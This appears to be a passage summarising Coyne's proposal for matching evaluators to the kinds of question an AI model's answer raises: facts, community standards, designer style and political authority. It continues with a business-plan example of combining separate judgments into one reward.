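Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the kind of question. Whether a dose of medicine is correct calls for evidence about a fact, and whether a word is offensive calls for evidence about a community. The designers can decide the assistant's style, since it is their product and no fact settles the matter. Whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. Most requests raise several kinds of question, so he suggests collecting separate judgments on each kind.

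For the business plan, one group could check whether costs exceed revenue, and the designers could set the tone. A representative group might decide how far an assistant should go in discouraging people from risking their own money. Each part would have its own rule for revised answers, so a corrected sum would replace the old one without affecting anyone's judgment of the tone. The developer would still have to combine the parts into a single reward. Coyne leaves open who should set the weights, saying only that the same three roles apply to that question.
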